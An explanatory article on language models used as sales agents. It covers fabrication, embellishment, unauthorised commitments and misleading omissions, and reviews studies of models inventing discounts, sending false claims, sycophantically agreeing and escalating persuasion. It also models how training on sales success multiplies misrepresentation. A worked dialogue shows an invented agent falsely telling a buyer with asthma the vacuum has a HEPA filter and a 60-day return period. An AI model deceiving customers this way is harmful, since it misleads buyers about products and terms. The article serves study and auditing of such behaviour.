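# Language models as salespeople: factual accuracy and manipulation in persuasive conversation

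## Persuasive sales dialogue and what it means to stay faithful to the facts

A sales agent is a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that a seller has instructed or trained to get customers to buy, book or sign up. Sellers use these agents in online shops' chat windows, on telemarketing calls, and in shopping assistants that mix sponsored products into their recommendations. Companies in the trade also publish research on them. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose team is mostly from the company Bairong, calls sales a high-impact use of language models and tests 15 models on selling financial services and consumer goods. In Chinese, the strongest did about as well as human salespeople with at least a year's experience, though both sold to a simulated customer played by a language model.

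A language model acting as a salesperson can mislead a customer by saying something false, or by saying only true things but selecting, slanting or trimming them so that the customer forms a false belief. Most of the difficulty in keeping it honest comes from the second method, because checking for false sentences won't catch it.

A system prompt is the standing text that an operator places before the conversation to set the model's role, aims and limits. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one kind of work, here usually sales conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a judge grades them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents, such as catalogue pages, and adds them to the text the model receives before it answers.

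### How selling differs from answering questions

When someone asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, nobody gains from a wrong answer. In a sale, the shop gains whenever the customer buys, but the customer gains only if the product suits them. A purchase usually benefits both, but their interests conflict when good advice would be not to buy that product.

The customer may also push back. Su and colleagues describe selling as asymmetric persuasion, in which the agent has to shift the attitude of someone who may resist, and they criticize earlier tests of conversational models for pairing the model with a cooperative or neutral partner. Their simulated customer has five difficulty levels, from easy to adversarial. The levels differ only in the customer's prompt, which sets how inclined the customer is to buy at the start and how they deal with salespeople. The average score across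 six models fell from 6.79 out of 10 with the easy customer to 4.98 with the adversarial one.

Half of that score is the customer's apparent intention to buy at the end of the conversation. The other half comes from an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output), which checks for four things: a spoken commitment to buy, an agreed next step, useful information drawn out of the customer, and resolved objections. This is a reasonable way to measure selling skill, but none of the four criteria is agreement with the product data, so an invented specification that settled the customer's worry could presumably earn credit as a resolved objection.

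A sales agent may have to supply the customer's goal. Builders of ordinary task-oriented systems, such as booking assistants, assume that the user already wants something. Chang and Chen (2024), in *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start with a user who has stated no goal. Their agent chats, watches for a topic related to something it can offer, and steers towards it. In one sample dialogue, the user says that she likes science fiction and fantasy, and the agent asks whether she has ever been to a themed restaurant. In an earlier version of the dataset, the agent made this transition in a single turn, which Chang and Chen thought too aggressive. In their version it takes about four and a half turns on average, which makes it smoother and probably harder for the user to notice.

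### The task in symbols

The formal version of the task comes from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Salesman*, who wrote it for telemarketing. At turn $t$ the customer says $U_t$, and software appends this to the conversation so far to give the history $H_t$. The model also receives a prompt $\mathcal{P}$, which holds a set of goals $G = \{g_1, \dots, g_n\}$ and a set of constraints $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_m\}$. For a shop, a goal might be "the customer orders the vacuum cleaner", and a constraint "quote no return period except the one in the policy". The agent's reply $A_t^*$ is the most probable text given all of that:

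$$A_t^* = \arg\max_{A_t} P(A_t \mid \mathcal{P}, H_t)$$

The reply must satisfy every constraint ($c(A_t) = 1$ for each $c$ in $C$) and should make achieving the goals in $G$ as likely as possible.

In theory, the constraints always take priority over the goals, because constraints are pass-or-fail and goals are a matter of degree. A reply that breaks a constraint is ruled out, however persuasive it is. This isn't guaranteed in a working model, because the operator writes the goals and constraints as sentences in the same prompt, and under the formula the reply is the most likely continuation of that text. If sentences that close deals are likely enough, the most likely reply can be one that breaks a constraint. To prevent this, someone has to train the model not to produce such replies or check each reply before it goes to the customer.

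A subtler gap is that each constraint tests one reply, $A_t$, on its own. A rule such as "state nothing false" is easy to write in that form, but "leave the customer with no false impression" is harder, because whether a reply misleads depends on what the customer asked earlier and what she has come to believe since.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A sales agent is faithful when what it says matches the product record, which includes catalogue data, prices, terms and policies. Factuality is whether what it says is true of the world, including on points the record doesn't cover.

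The distinction between faithfulness and factuality goes back to research on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) checked one-sentence news summaries for anything the original article did not support. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it never mentioned the year of the election. A model's summary gave the year as 2016. The year was correct, so the detail was factual, but it was unfaithful because the article did not include it.

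Maynez and colleagues were happy to accept information in a summary that was not in the original article, provided it was true. Their annotators found unsupported material in more than 70% of the summaries, and where a model had brought in information from outside the article, it was wrong over 90% of the time. Those models are many generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But even with a much better model, the permissive rule looks worse in a shop than in a newsroom. A model may well have learned from old reviews that a certain range of vacuum cleaners has washable filters, but ranges change by year and by country, and the shop cannot tell whether the claim is true of the ones it sells without looking it up.

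A claim can also be faithful to its source and still be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, which is consistent with its training data but false. The same can happen in retail when a manufacturer fits a smaller battery and nobody updates the catalogue. An agent that quotes the old running time is faithful to the catalogue but wrong, and grounding (tying each claim to the product record) will not help until someone corrects the record.

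Published work uses the word "hallucination" inconsistently, so anyone comparing hallucination rates has to check which failure each paper counted. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use it for both failures, which they call factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that conflicts with the model's input or training data. They treat factual error as a separate problem, partly because judging factuality requires an outside authority, which may be hard to define or in dispute. Checking a sales agent's faithfulness requires only the record, so it is much easier to automate than checking factuality.

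### Four faults

An unsupported claim is any statement about the product or its terms that the product record does not back up. The worst kind is a *fabrication*, which states a specific invented fact, such as a certification, a test result or a material. *Embellishment* is inflated or vague praise that is hard to prove false but still raises expectations, such as "a real treat for your floors". The two differ in how specific they are, and annotators can reasonably disagree about how to classify a given sentence.

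An *unauthorised commitment* is a discount, refund or term that the agent offers without the seller's approval. It is an unusual kind of false statement because the seller can make it true later by honouring it. A customer who relied on the offer has a stake in whether the seller does so.

A *misleading omission* leaves out a fact the buyer needs, such as a flaw, a price or a sponsorship. It can occur without a false statement or bad faith. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who sincerely and reasonably believes a conclusion, knows a true fact that the listener might count as evidence against it, and withholds that fact for fear that it would mislead. Many salespeople would recognise this reasoning, but their sincerity may not reassure a customer who later learns the fact.

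### A vacuum cleaner and a buyer with asthma

An invented product record for a cordless vacuum cleaner lists a price of £249, a battery that runs for 40 minutes and a 14-day return period, but contains nothing about filters. A buyer with asthma opens the shop's chat, and the conversation lasts six turns, each made up of her message and the agent's reply.

The customer asks about price and running time, and the agent tells her £249 and 40 minutes. She mentions her asthma and asks whether the machine would suit her. The agent answers that it gives "a beautifully fresh, gentle clean" and would be lovely in a home like hers. When she asks about the filter, the agent explains that HEPA filters, a high-efficiency type, trap very fine dust and that many people with asthma look for them. She asks whether this model has one, and the agent says, "Yes, a sealed HEPA filter." She still hesitates over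 the price, so the agent tells her to try it for 60 days and return it for a full refund if it affects her chest. Finally, she asks whether there is anything else she should know before ordering. The agent replies that a full charge lasts 40 minutes, so she may want to clean a larger flat in two sessions.

| Seller's turn | Against the record | Against the world | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. £249, 40 minutes | Matches | True if the record is right | Faithful |
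| 2. "Beautifully fresh, gentle clean" | No support | Too vague to test | Embellishment |
| 3. HEPA filters trap fine dust | No claim about this product | True | True but misleading: misleading omission |
| 4. This model has a sealed HEPA filter | No support | Unknown | Fabrication |
| 5. 60 days to return it | Contradicts the 14 days | False unless the shop honours it | Unauthorised commitment |
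| 6. A charge lasts 40 minutes | Matches | True if the record is right | Misleading omission |

The third turn does the most damage, and its fault is the hardest to see. She asked about this machine and got an accurate sentence about filters in general, from which a listener would naturally infer that the machine has such a filter. She needed to know that the shop has no information on whether it does. A program that compares product claims with the record would not flag this turn, because the agent made no claim about the product.

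Turn four is a fabrication even though the manufacturer may well fit a HEPA filter, because the agent had no basis for the claim and would have said the same about a machine without one. The label for turn two is the most debatable. The customer had asked about asthma, so a strict annotator could read "gentle" as a health claim specific enough to count as fabrication.

The last reply sounds candid because it volunteers a limitation. It is faithful on its own, so labeling it in the table requires the rest of the conversation. By then the customer believes that the machine has a filter, which nobody has confirmed, and that the return period is more than four times its actual length. The agent corrected neither belief. At turn three, the agent could have answered faithfully by saying that the product data do not mention the filter, so the shop cannot say whether the machine suits someone with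 asthma, but the manufacturer should be able to. That answer satisfies every constraint, but it may lose the sale, which conflicts with the goal in the prompt.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is not a fault in itself. An agent that tells the owner of a one-room flat that 40 minutes is enough for a home that size persuades her by giving her a reason. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or hiding its purpose, rather than by giving them reasons. This definition is workable, but it leaves out a real dispute.

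The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics commonly called manipulative. The second is exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of the other, which covers a good deal of ordinary sales talk. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what such tactics have in common. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the slow drift from science fiction to restaurants well, but it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which most people still call manipulative even though the target notices them.

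Other philosophers treat trickery as central to manipulation. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without tricking them. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account allows for such cases by counting both deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness as manipulation. The definition above follows his approach and adds hidden purpose as a third form.

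Mills holds that manipulators must believe the reasons they offer are bad, while others require only that the reasons be bad in fact. This disagreement matters more for language models than it did for people, because it is unsettled whether a model "knows" that it has no evidence for a HEPA filter. Mills's test therefore can't be clearly applied to turn four, but the second test can at least be used to determine whether the buyer received a bad reason.

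European regulators have gone further and do not require that a person intend to manipulate. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. Although the Act uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even without any intention to manipulate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets the European Commission's guidelines the same way, saying it is enough that the system deploys the technique. The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban. According to DLA Piper's summary, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it must explain the system's objectives and how it works. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes a passage from the guidelines under which personalised advertising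 is "not inherently manipulative", as long as it avoids the prohibited techniques and does not exploit vulnerabilities.

The regulators focus less than many philosophers do on the manipulator's state of mind and more on the consequences. In principle, the ban doesn't cover uses that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. For most philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey, a lie can be manipulation even if it doesn't harm the buyer. A disappointing £249 purchase would probably not reach the AI Act's threshold. A machine that blows fine dust around the home of someone with asthma might, depending on how the dust affected her lungs rather than on the wording of turn four.

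## How unsupported claims are counted and how they build up over a conversation

In the table of six replies to the buyer with asthma, a person labeled each reply by comparing it with the product record. A shop with thousands of conversations a day needs a program to do most of that work and usually wants a single error rate, which depends a lot on what the program counts.

### From a transcript to a rate

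A checker splits each reply into claims, which are statements that someone could confirm or refute separately. "It costs £249 and runs for 40 minutes" contains two claims. For each claim, the checker looks for the relevant entry in the product record and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the record. It then counts the labels and reports a rate per claim, per turn or per conversation.

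In the vacuum-cleaner conversation, the agent made six claims about the product or its terms: the price, the running time, the gentle clean, the filter, the return period and the running time again. The record supports three of them, so 50% of the claims are unsupported. An unsupported claim appears in 50% of the turns and, because there is only one conversation, in 100% of conversations. A checker that skips "gentle clean" as too vague gets rates of 40% per claim and 33% per turn. If it also splits "a sealed HEPA filter" into two claims, one about the type of filter and one about the seal, the rate per claim goes back up to 50%, although the agent has said nothing new. All of these figures are defensible, but none of them includes the two misleading omissions.

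*HalluDetect* (2025) counts unsupported claims made by a legal chatbot that answers questions about matters such as consumer courts. A language model reads one turn at a time and lists the passages it considers unsupported, with a reason for each. A second prompt gives each passage a severity score, and only the severe ones count toward the conversation's total. Severity scores would also be useful in a shop, because a wrong return period harms a customer more than an exaggerated claim about freshness. But the total then also depends on where the severity cut-off is set.

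*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) checked claims against records on a larger scale. It studied a simulation in which several language models, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each business starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, buys stock, sets prices and exchanges emails with its rivals. A language model sorts the emails into categories, and a separate step extracts their factual claims about identities, prices, balances, inventory and past actions. Ordinary code then compares these claims with the simulator's log, so no language model decides whether an extracted claim is true.

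Of 2,583 emails from 13 models, 12.6% were misaligned, a category that covers threats, collusion and manipulation as well as false claims. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, or roughly 8% of all emails. The operators had told the agents to run a profitable business and given no instruction for or against deception. The emails were between rival businesses rather than from a seller to consumers, and were often about payments and transfers of stock.

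The least reliable step was finding the claims. When Li and colleagues reran the whole procedure with models from two other families, 339 of 472 disagreements over flagged emails arose because one model had not extracted a claim that the other had. Where both had extracted comparable claims, the code gave different verdicts in only 2 of the 472. A claim that isn't extracted can't be marked false, so missed claims make the count too low.

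They also had to leave statements about cash balances out of the verdict. Balances change during the day, and the code was marking honest statements as false because it compared them with a balance logged at a different time. Stock levels and sale prices would cause the same problem in a shop, so the shop needs to keep a record of what they were when the agent spoke.

### How a small rate grows

Let $p$ be the probability that one of the seller's turns contains an unsupported claim, and suppose that the turns are independent. A single turn is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ turns are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that a conversation contains at least one bad turn is therefore

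$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Rate per turn | 4 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If 0.5% of an agent's replies contain an unsupported claim, the company can truthfully say that 99.5% of replies are free of them, even though nearly one in ten 20-turn conversations contains at least one. Su and colleagues allow up to 20 rounds in their sales tests, so a conversation of this length is not extreme.

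The turns of a real conversation probably aren't independent. The average number of bad turns per conversation is $np$ either way, but the number of customers affected depends on how those turns are spread. Suppose all the bad turns come from a tenth of conversations, perhaps those about products with sparse records, and the rate there is 5% per turn. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but only 6.4% of 20-turn conversations contain a bad turn, and the customers in them are more likely to hear several.

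Extrapolating from short tests is even less accurate when there is drift, a fall in faithfulness as the conversation goes on. Suppose an agent's error rate is 0.2% in the first turn and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each turn. The average over four turns is 0.5%, and 2% of four-turn conversations contain an unsupported claim, the same as in the table. By turn 20 the error rate is 4%, and about 35% of 20-turn conversations contain an unsupported claim. The formula predicts 9.5% from the four-turn average.

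Giving each turn its own $p$ would easily account for a rising error rate, but it is harder to account for earlier errors changing the chance of later ones. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own previous replies. Once it has made up "a sealed HEPA filter", a later reply is much more likely to repeat the claim or to add that the filter needs replacing once a year. The errors then come in runs, and the auditor has to decide whether a repeated fabrication counts once or twice.

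A survival curve avoids some of this by plotting the share of conversations that are still error-free after each turn. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) does this for interactive fiction, with six models and 100 films, and counts a run as failed when the model contradicts the story. After 20 turns, 42% of runs with the strongest model, GPT-5.2, had no contradictions. A constant failure rate of about 4.2% per turn would give the same result. Interactive fiction is only an analogy for selling, so this rate shouldn't be applied to sales conversations.

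Two details of that benchmark do apply to sales conversations. First, GPT-5.2 seems to have lasted longer partly because it advanced the plot slowly, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got further into the story before it failed. A rate per turn favors a model that does little in each turn, and it would likewise favor a terse sales agent over a talkative one. Second, only 3.5% of runs reached 100 turns without an explicit conflict, and most of those still failed to deliver everything the story had committed them to. A sales audit that looked for contradictions and ignored omissions would miss similar failures.

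### When the judge makes mistakes

Shops and researchers use an LLM judge for much of the labelling because there are too many conversations for people to read them all. If false claims are rare, even a good judge can produce a misleading count.

Suppose a judge checks 10,000 sales pitches, of which 1% are false. It catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. That means it flags 90 of the 100 false pitches and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. It labels almost 99% of all the pitches correctly, but 52% of its 189 flags are wrong because honest pitches outnumber false ones 99 to 1.

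False alarms also make changes in the share of false pitches look smaller. If that share rises from 1% to 1.5%, the judge correctly flags 135 pitches and raises 98.5 false alarms on average, for a total of 233.5 flags. The share has risen by 50%, but the number of flags by only about 24%. A shop that compared flags before and after changing its system prompt would see about half of the real percentage increase.

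In general, if $q$ is the true share of false pitches, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is

$$f = sq + a(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

With $f = 1.89\%$, $s = 90\%$ and $a = 1\%$, the second equation gives the true rate of 1%. This correction is worth making, but it requires knowing $a$ quite precisely. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1.5% while the correction still uses 1%, the corrected estimate rises to 1.56%, and the agent seems over 50% more dishonest even though its behavior hasn't changed.

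False alarms are a particular danger when measuring drift. Late turns come with long transcripts and are full of phrases such as "the one I mentioned", so a judge could easily raise more false alarms on them than on early turns, which would look just like drift. To rule this out, people have to label a large sample of late, honest turns by hand. Even with a sample of 1,000, if the judge wrongly flagged ten turns, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

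Li and colleagues validated their email classifier on 50 emails labelled by one author, and it matched 92% of the labels. The sample is small, and the same author had written the definitions. This is less of a problem than it would be in a shop, because misaligned emails were common. If 12.6% of emails were misaligned, the imaginary judge above would be right in about 93% of its flags. If only 1% of pitches were false, a random sample of 50 would contain no false ones about 60% of the time.

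Judges also disagree. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) had four models label the same 300 conversations by which side of an argument the assistant had taken. All four agreed on 70.3%, and agreement between pairs ranged from 77.7% to 90.0%. One judge repeated its label 92.0% of the time when given the same conversations with a differently formatted prompt. Judges should do better on product claims, because whether a record lists a HEPA filter is a clearer question than whether an assistant has taken sides, but they would need to do much better to measure a rate of 1%.

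### Why later turns might be worse

A search found no studies that track faithfulness turn by turn in sales conversations. Drift in these conversations is therefore still a plausible hypothesis, and the case for it comes mostly from other kinds of conversation.

Models don't always become less accurate as a conversation gets longer. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn questions, found that the rate of hallucination per turn rises over the conversation in tasks that require citations but falls in coding tasks. The proposed causes are therefore worth considering separately.

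The simplest explanation for the drift is that later questions are harder to answer from the record. Customers tend to ask about price first and filters later, and the record is more likely to cover price. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared assistants' conversations with people and with simulated users, and found more hallucination in those with people, per conversation and per utterance. People asked for specifics the assistants did not know, such as a particular weather forecast or a web address for learning a skill. Some of the gap may come from the labelling, since the people flagged errors in their own conversations while outside annotators labelled the simulated ones. The study was not about selling, but the same mechanism should apply to sales conversations. If this mechanism explains most of the drift, the agent is equally unreliable throughout, and the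 remedy is to fill gaps in the record or get the agent to admit them.

A complete record wouldn't be enough, though. In the vending simulation, the agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked with their banking tool. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read its ledger within the previous simulated day. Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that a tool could settle, only 20.5% came immediately after a check of any such claim. Claims that followed a relevant check were false more often (44.1%) than the rest (29.1%). That difference could have been chance once Li and colleagues adjusted for the type of claim and the model, but it is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that access to the data will keep an agent's claims accurate.

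Objections are another likely cause, because an invented fact helps the seller most when the customer objects. In Zhang and colleagues' telemarketing tests, factual scores were low for objection handling. The best-known evidence on how models respond to pushback, however, comes from management consulting. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When a consultant questioned an answer, GPT-4 first added more statistics to support it. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion. After that it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

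Walsh reports the model's tactics but doesn't count false statements. Fabrications could enter at the first of these stages, when the model adds statistics to defend a conclusion that may be wrong. The consultants also chose which answers to challenge and presumably challenged the doubtful ones hardest, so some of the escalation may reflect harder problems. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and nobody had told it to sell anything.

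Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, give a reason to doubt that pushback triggers the tactics. They simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five more recent models, varied the user's style of reply, and labelled the persuasive techniques in the models' turns. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, and the density of persuasion stayed about the same whether the user was friendly, corrected the model or argued with it. This doesn't quite refute the consultant study, because when nearly every turn already contains a technique, a measure based on their presence can hardly rise and could miss an increase in intensity. The most common technique was an appeal to logic (68.9% of turns), which is often just an explanation. Neither study measured whether the persuasive statements were true.

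A model may also build on its own earlier claims. *HalluHard* attributes the rise in citation tasks to the model receiving the full conversation each time it writes a reply, so a court case invented in turn two can be reused in turn four. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also receives the full conversation in the coding tasks, where the rate fell.

The same tendency towards consistency may also lead a model that has once refused to accept a falsehood to keep refusing, because its refusal is in the conversation history. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, calls this refusal inertia and argues that it makes models look more robust than they are. To remove it, Cai had one model try to talk another into a wrong answer on 50 simple facts, with up to eight attempts per fact, and wiped the target's memory before each attempt.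 The target gave the wrong answer at least once for 90% to 96% of the facts, depending on how the persuading model chose its approach.

Those percentages look worse than they are because they accumulate over repeated attempts, as errors do over turns. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, 33% per attempt would reach 96% after eight. The benchmark is also small, and one model, DeepSeek-Chat, played the persuader, the target and the judge. Cai did not test a target that kept its memory, so the experiment shows that the model can be persuaded when it has no memory of earlier attempts, but doesn't measure how much an earlier refusal would have helped it resist. The experiment is also a poor analogy for a sales agent, because the model was the one being persuaded and each attempt was a new conversation. It does suggest that a sales agent's first answer matters, since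 an agent that says at turn three that the record doesn't mention a filter may be more likely to say so again at turn four.

A model may follow its instructions less reliably as the context grows. A rule such as "quote only the listed return period" at the start of the prompt is, after 20 turns, a small part of the text the model reads before its next reply. The survival curves from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* are consistent with this, since the models kept fewer of their commitments as the story went on, but a constant failure rate would also produce such curves. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested the effect of length more directly by placing yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset in conversations of different lengths and types. Both length and the type of conversation affected accuracy, and the paper describes the existing evidence on length as scant.

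In the vending simulation, by contrast, misaligned emails became less frequent over the year. Their odds fell by about 10% for every 30 simulated days, which over a full year would bring them down to about a quarter of their initial value. Li and colleagues had expected an increase, partly because models tend to lose coherence over long tasks. Bankruptcies among the worst agents can't fully explain the decline, because it also appeared within individual agents' runs. A year of emails between competitors is very different from a 20-turn chat with a customer, so I can't conclude from this that sales agents improve with time.

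The last proposed cause is a tendency to agree with the customer. Nogueira and colleagues measured a similar tendency, but with opinions instead of product facts. A simulated user talked to 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese about 38 topics, including abortion, vaccines and free trade. In some conversations the user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion, and in others the user argued one side without asking for it. For 300 of these five-turn conversations, a judge labelled the assistant's position after every turn as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

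Of the 289 conversations with valid labels throughout, 31.5% kept the same verdict from turn 1 to turn 5. Among conversations where the user took a side, 44.0% began with a verdict that did not match the user's view and ended with one that did. Some of the changes are due to inconsistent labelling by the judge. If its 92% agreement with itself means that about 4% of its labels are random errors, roughly a fifth of conversations with a steady verdict would appear to contain a change. That leaves most of the observed changes unexplained, and random errors would not shift verdicts towards the user's view so consistently.

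Product claims may be more stable than political opinions. Under direct questioning, the assistants mostly held their positions on matters of scientific consensus, such as the shape of the Earth, although some gave way on vaccines, climate and evolution when the user argued at length. When the user argued, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored the user's side on 94.7% of topics and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 7.9%, so language models don't inevitably give way.

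These results seem to conflict with the consultant study, in which GPT-4 defended its position when challenged. This may be because the consultants were disputing a recommendation the model had already made, while many of Nogueira and colleagues' conversations started from a neutral position. In a sale, agreeing with the customer and defending a recommendation can produce the same false claim. If a customer says she could only justify the price with two months to try the machine, falsely offering her a 60-day return period both agrees with her and helps close the sale.

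### What the sales benchmarks score

SalesLLM, a benchmark by Su and colleagues, has long conversations and product data for every scenario, so it could in principle measure drift, but its score does not check claims against the product data. A small classifier measures buying intent by sorting customers into five levels, from insulting to clearly ready to buy. A judge scores selling skill from the agent's goal and the conversation. The judge's prompt, published in abridged form, lists "over-promising" as a fault but includes no product record that the judge could use to detect it.

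The simulated customer can't spot a plausible fabrication either because, according to the sales script, only the agent can see the product information. Su and colleagues report a strong correlation between the benchmark's scores and human ratings ($r = 0.86$), but the human annotators saw only the transcript and the agent's goal, so they could not have spotted a plausible fabrication. The correlation is good evidence that the benchmark measures what experienced salespeople regard as skilful selling, but it is not evidence that the benchmark measures honesty.

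Su and colleagues report that agents occasionally invented discounts to win the customer over, despite explicit instructions to keep to the script. They also compare a DeepSeek-Chat conversation that scored 8.5 with a GPT-4o conversation that scored 4.2, and attribute part of DeepSeek-Chat's success to "beneficial hallucinations", plausible details that were not in the script. In the published excerpt, the agent tells a runner who has not mentioned a size, "We have your size in stock." This is a single example, and the paper gives no rate, but it shows that the benchmark can treat a conversation as a model of good selling even when it contains an unsupported claim.

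*SmartSalesBench* (2026) concentrates on the buyer's resistance. According to *Selling in the Wild* (2026), it has twelve reluctant buyer personas talk to agents selling 15 smartphones for up to 20 turns. The benchmark's experiments comprise 13,680 simulated conversations. Three small language models score resistance and "Fidelity", and the benchmark averages their scores. Fidelity here means how well the simulated buyer keeps to its persona, so an agent could invent a phone's battery life without lowering the score. None of the measures named in the paper's conclusion covers whether the agent's statements about the phones are true.

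Scores on both benchmarks depend on the simulated customer. For SalesLLM, Su and colleagues tested 15 models against two customers, a prompted GPT-4o and CustomerLM, a smaller model they had fine-tuned on more than 8,000 sales dialogues. Across the 15 models, the scores from the two customers correlated at $r = 0.57$ in Chinese and only $r = 0.24$ in English. The English scores with one customer therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in those with the other ($r^2 \approx 0.06$).

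Su and colleagues explain this by saying that GPT-4o is easier to persuade than CustomerLM, which resists for longer, so the best models' results are closer together when GPT-4o plays the customer. In their example, an agent returns to a hesitant customer with a limited-time discount, stories of happy buyers and a warning about low stock. CustomerLM first puts the decision off and eventually replies, "Please stop messaging me about this." GPT-4o tends to stay polite under such pressure, so the same tactics do the agent less harm. GPT-4o also starts behaving like the salesperson more often, in 17.44% of its turns against 8.8% for CustomerLM.

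Chance probably explains part of the difference between the two rankings too. For each customer, the English scores of all 15 models lie within one point of each other and come from a single run, so small random differences can change the order. With only 15 models, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. An English ranking from one customer is therefore weak evidence about the ranking from the other. The data also don't establish that the two customers' rankings differ more in English than in Chinese.

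In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief in a proposition after every message from a persuading model. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a good deal early on, then partly returned to their original view. Language models given an ordinary prompt to simulate the people being persuaded did not reproduce these patterns, and they responded too readily to a naive persuader. When Moore and colleagues replaced them with a simulated person that keeps an explicit, numerical record of its beliefs, the ranking of the persuading models changed.

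Their propositions came from debates and personal decisions rather than shopping, but the finding affects counts of unsupported claims as well as rankings of salespeople. A simulated customer who gives in at turn four won't ask the difficult question that might have come up at turn ten. The agent then has fewer occasions to invent an answer, so its error rate will look lower than it would with the buyer who has asthma.

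## Training on sales success and the rise of misrepresentation

A sales agent can score highly on the SalesLLM benchmark even when it makes an unsupported claim. A company can train its agent on a score like this or on actual purchases. Either way, training reinforces whatever the agent said before the sale, whether or not it was true. If the agent occasionally makes a false claim and buyers like that claim slightly better than the honest alternative, training will encourage more of them, even if nobody asks for them.

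### How selection multiplies a rare fault

Suppose a model writes two pitches for a product, a buyer picks one, and the company trains the model on the winner. Let $q$ be the share of pitches that are embellished and $w$ the probability that an embellished pitch beats an honest one. Both pitches are embellished with probability $q^2$, and then the winner is too. The pair is mixed with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the embellished pitch wins a share $w$ of those contests. The share of embellished pitches among the winners is therefore

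$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)w$$

If 1% of pitches are embellished and $w = 0.6$, this gives 1.198%, or about 1.2%. Subtracting $q$ from both sides shows what drives the growth:

$$q' - q = q(1-q)(2w-1)$$

While $q$ is small, each round multiplies it by about $2w$, which is 1.2 here. The rise per round is largest when half the pitches are embellished and shrinks after that because fewer honest pitches are left to beat. The table starts from 1% and assumes that the trained model reproduces the mix of winners exactly and that buyers' preferences stay the same.

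| Rounds | $w = 0.55$ | $w = 0.6$ | $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.9% | 24.0% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 29.1% | 95.9% |

With $w = 0.6$, embellished pitches become the majority after 25 rounds. An audit after the first round would probably miss the change, since judge errors can easily hide a rise from 1% to 1.2%.

The share of embellished pitches stops growing when every pitch is embellished, or earlier if buyers stop preferring embellished ones. The share stays constant at $w = 0.5$ and falls when $w$ is lower. The company can also stop the growth by removing some of the embellished winners before training. If it removes a fraction $d$ of them, the early growth factor drops to about $2w(1-d)$, which is below 1 once $d$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2w)$. This threshold is one sixth for $w = 0.6$ and three eighths for $w = 0.8$.

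A majority vote by a panel of buyers favors the preferred pitch more strongly than individual buyers do. If each of 20 buyers independently picks the embellished pitch 60% of the time, it wins the vote about 81% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Buyers on real panels don't vote independently, so the effect will usually be weaker.

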